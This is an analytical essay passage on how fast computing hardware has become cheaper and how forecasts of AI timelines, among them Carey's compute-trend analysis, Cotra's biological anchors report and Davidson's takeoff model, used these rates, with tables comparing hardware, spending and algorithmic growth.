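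Chipmakers also had large margins in the 1990s. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* looked up Intel's accounts for 1997, in the middle of the fastest period of improvement on record. Intel had $25 billion in revenue and $10 billion in production costs, a gross margin of 60%. Moving from that margin to Nvidia's in 2026 would raise prices 1.6-fold for the same production cost. At a rate of tenfold every 12 years, that offsets about two and a half years of progress, so margins can't explain a slowdown that has lasted a decade.

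They explain even less for AMD, whose cards often had the best price-performance. The same commenter found that AMD earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023, so it had little room to cut prices.

The CPU data allow a rough split between prices and performance. If scores rise faster than cost per unit of speed falls, the tested chips must have become more expensive. On the integer rate test, prices seem to have fallen about 26% a year from 2000 to 2005, then risen about 10% a year until 2015. The slowdown after 2005 on this test therefore came entirely from prices, while performance was growing faster. After 2015, performance growth slowed. This split is uncertain because prices are available for few of the tested machines, and some of the apparent price rise may reflect machines with more chips.

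Floating-point scores kept improving after 2015, yet the cost of floating-point computing rose, so CPU prices must have increased sharply. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing had made CPUs with good floating-point performance more expensive. For GPUs, the slow years from 2017 to 2022 began with the cryptocurrency boom and ended with the pandemic shortages, so part of that slowdown may have been temporary.

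### Chip area used for other arithmetic

Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs only at single precision because Epoch AI had found similar trends at other precisions. Nvidia began giving chip space to Tensor Cores in 2017, just as the single-precision trend slowed.

This can explain only part of the slowdown. By 2022, single-precision speed per dollar was about 2.7 times lower than if the pre-2015 trend had continued. To account for the whole shortfall, the single-precision units' share of the chip would have had to fall to little more than a third of what it had been. The trend also covers AMD's and Intel's cards, which do not have Nvidia's Tensor Cores.

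## How AI forecasts used the figures

The rate at which computing gets cheaper matters most to a forecast when the predicted development depends on prices falling. For example, a computation that must become 1,000 times cheaper before anyone will pay for it needs three tenfold improvements in price-performance, or two if the buyer's budget also grows tenfold.

| Tenfold time (years) | Wait with a fixed budget (years) | Wait with a tenfold larger budget (years) |
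| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 17 | 51 | 34 |

The larger budget saves 4 years if hardware improves at the old norm, but 17 years at Bergal's single-precision rate.

### Forecasts that used AI Impacts' range

*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, made an early forecast of this kind six weeks after AI Impacts published its 2017 estimate. It cites AI Impacts for a tenfold fall in the price of computing every 4 to 12 years, and the blogger considered the slower end more realistic. In the post's most demanding scenario, the computing needed to match a human had to become 10,000 times cheaper than in 2015. At 12 years per tenfold fall, that would happen in 2063, which the blogger took as a rough upper bound.

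The bound depends almost entirely on how fast computing prices fall. A tenfold fall every four years would give 2031, while one every 16 years, the slow end of AI Impacts' own range, would give 2079. But with middling assumptions about the brain and budgets, the same post put the date at roughly 2017, with no further price fall needed.

The range had much less effect on the conclusion of *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018), a guest post for AI Impacts. OpenAI had found that the computing used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, and Carey asked how long this could go on before the experiments became unaffordable. Carey assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 years (the long-run norm) to 12 years (the PassMark trend).

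The calculation subtracts the yearly fall in computing prices from the yearly growth in computing per experiment, both measured in orders of magnitude. Computing per experiment was growing by 1.03 orders a year, and prices were falling by 0.25 at the fast rate or 0.083 at the slow one, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.28 years or every 1.05 years. Carey gives 1.4 and 1.1 years because the formula mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years computing took to grow tenfold, as the growth in orders of magnitude per year.

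Whatever the spending limit, slow hardware progress shortens the time to reach it by less than a fifth. Carey concluded that the growth could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Most of that range comes from who might pay and from the possibility that specialised chips would make computing another 1,000 times cheaper, and little of it comes from tripling the time price-performance takes to grow tenfold.

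*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on computing and AI forecasts, accepts Carey's argument that spending must eventually stop growing but doubts that AI Impacts' data are suitable for estimating price trends. It also warns that spending may not account for all the growth that general hardware trends can't explain, because those trends miss changes such as the move from CPUs to GPUs.

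Lohn and Musser (2022) also used AI Impacts' figures in *AI and Compute*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They cited a doubling of computing per dollar every 2.3 years since the 1940s and every three to five years in the past decade. The first figure corresponds to AI Impacts' estimate of tenfold growth in FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years, not the four-year norm, so the slowdown they describe is milder than the usual one. In an endnote, they call much of the underlying data outdated or "of dubious quality", but explain that their conclusion hardly depends on it.

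They showed this by extending OpenAI's trend until training one model would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year. If computing prices stayed constant, that would happen in June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every four years, it would happen in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, it would happen six months later, in May 2027.

Lohn and Musser also reported that, at Google's rental prices, Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more FLOPS per dollar than the V100 of three years earlier. That comparison uses single precision. At the same rents, the A100's Tensor Cores offered about 2.1 times as many peak half-precision FLOPS per dollar as the V100's. Lohn and Musser acknowledged that lower precision had made training two to three times faster, but a forecaster who took only the 5% figure from their brief would conclude that AI hardware had almost stopped improving.

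The trend in both analyses had already broken. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, written in 2021, reports that the computing used in the largest experiments doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. Lohn and Musser's own numbers also suggest a break, although they wrote that the growth had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train (a petaFLOPS-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), while the trend predicted 20,000. The largest experiment Carey considered, from 2017, had used 1,860.

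### The biological anchors report

Hardware prices had a larger role in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, usually known as "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, using reference points such as the computing done by a human brain. She then used trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to forecast when someone could afford to train one.

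According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after growing by six orders of magnitude. This rate, a tenfold gain every 8.3 years, is about half as fast as AI Impacts' long-run norm but faster than its 2017 range. The six orders of magnitude are half as many as computing per dollar gained in the previous 60 years.

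To show that progress on this scale was feasible, Cotra listed improvements that could plausibly arrive over about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, including low precision and faster connections | 6 |
| Research costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 |
| Purchase price spread over a longer useful life | 2 |
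| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |

These multiply to a factor of 144, or a tenfold gain every 9.3 years. That is slightly slower than the assumed rate, which would give a factor of 256 over 20 years.

The first two rows alone give a factor of 18, or a tenfold gain about every 16 years, which is the slow end of AI Impacts' 2017 range. Cotra's rate is faster largely because of the other three rows, which make computing cheaper without making chips faster. Two of those three gains occur only if chips improve slowly, since a chip stays useful longer when its replacement is not much better. These two gains partly offset a slowdown, but they wouldn't occur if chips returned to the old norm of a tenfold gain every four years.

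Cotra described the hardware estimates as "unusually unstable" and expected talking to an expert could easily change them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra had worked mostly on how much computing a transformative AI would need and relatively little on price-performance.

The hardware rate mattered more in Cotra's forecast than in Carey's analysis because Cotra expected spending to reach a ceiling of about 1% of the largest country's economic output. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. If the halving took 2.5 years, hardware would supply nearly half of the remaining growth, and each further tenfold increase in effective computing would take about 4 years. It would take 5.2 years at Bergal's rate of tenfold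 hardware growth every 17 years, and 2.6 years at the norm of tenfold every four years. An error in the hardware rate could therefore move a date in the 2050s by many years.

The blogger Nostalgebraist made a similar criticism, that the model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that this was only one of many assumptions and that the model was still useful for turning them into a date. Nostalgebraist was right that the result depended on a few weakly supported numbers, but the rate of hardware improvement was not the one that turned out to be badly wrong.

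### After the faster GPU estimates of 2022

Epoch AI's main 2022 estimate, a tenfold gain in price-performance every 8.2 years, was almost identical to Cotra's assumption, so people already using the biological anchors model had a reason to keep its hardware rate. The estimate was a bigger change for forecasters who had relied on AI Impacts.

Hobbhahn, a co-author of the 2022 study, also reran Cotra's model. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he put the most likely period for transformative AI at 2025 to 2040. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used a single value for the halving time of computing prices instead of a range.

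Some forecasters kept both the slow and the fast rates as scenarios. *Notes* (2023), a set of personal notes on generative AI, estimates how long the computing used for training can keep doubling every six months. The estimate is about 8 more years if computing prices fall tenfold every 12 years, and about 12 if they fall tenfold every 7 years and specialised hardware also improves moderately. Specialised hardware accounts for three of the four extra years, so the faster fall in prices adds about one. The subtraction that Carey used also gives one extra year: at a fixed spending limit, the doubling can last 9 years instead of 8 if prices fall tenfold every 7 years rather than every 12.

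Epoch AI also used its GPU data to estimate past training costs. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), it combined the data with estimates of the computing used to train 124 AI systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that the cost of a final training run had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year. It cautioned that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller.

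Tom Davidson's 2023 model dropped the fixed rate. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that it forecasts hardware and algorithms with semi-endogenous growth models, in which progress depends on the amount of research and each further gain takes more effort. The historical time for a tenfold improvement in price-performance can help calibrate such a model, but the future rate depends on investment. Hardware can improve faster than the trend if AI companies invest heavily in chip research, and improvement slows if research funding stops growing.

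In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson were both fairly close on hardware prices and spending. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve 30% a year, but it improved about 200%. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 for human-level AI, compared with its original median of 2043. Cheaper computing can explain very little of that 13-year shift, because the hardware rate hardly changed.

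Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still uses the estimate of 49% a year for AI chips, the most recent hardware figure that forecasters can extrapolate. Cotra's assumption amounts to 32% a year, and over five years the difference compounds to a factor of about 1.8.

### Hardware compared with spending and algorithms

The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold. Multiplying the last two gives 5.2, so they account for roughly the whole increase in computing, although the chip figure covers a shorter period. Better algorithms add a further factor of about 3.0 a year by making each operation more useful. In orders of magnitude, the contributions are:

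| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher spending | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.49 | 0.17 |

Hardware therefore accounts for about a seventh of the total. Its share falls to about a tenth if its growth is 30% a year, which is roughly the rate without the gain from 4-bit numbers.

The other two figures, for spending and algorithms, are also uncertain, but they would have to be very wrong to change the order. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Even at 2.4, spending contributes more than twice as much as hardware. For algorithms, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* reports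 an average of 44-fold a year. That figure measures the fall in the computing that later models need to reach a fixed level of ability, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

These figures greatly change the example of a 1,000-fold improvement. The next table shows how many years it would take before a developer can train with 1,000 times as much effective computing, which is computing adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. The columns add the other sources of growth to hardware growth, first using Cotra's and Davidson's slow rate for algorithms and then the current rate.

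| Tenfold time for hardware | Hardware alone | With algorithms at 1.3-fold a year | With algorithms at 3-fold a year | With algorithms at 3-fold and spending at 3.5-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 24 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 36 | 15.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 17 | 51 | 17.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Choosing between the fastest and slowest hardware rates makes a difference of 39 years when nothing else improves, but five months with current growth in spending and algorithms. The disagreement over AI Impacts' figures therefore matters much less for a forecast of 2030 than it did for one of 2050.

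Adding the rates like this assumes that the three sources are independent, which they may not be. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* argues that researchers find better algorithms largely because they can afford to test more of them. If so, cheaper hardware also contributes to the second row of the breakdown, though a larger research budget could pay for the same experiments.

Growth in spending is harder to sustain than improvements in hardware or algorithms. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of the largest training run would rise 1,000-fold in five and a half years. If spending then stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at their current pace, another 1,000-fold gain would take a year and a half longer at the slowest hardware rate than at the fastest. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 30% a year, the difference would be nine years.
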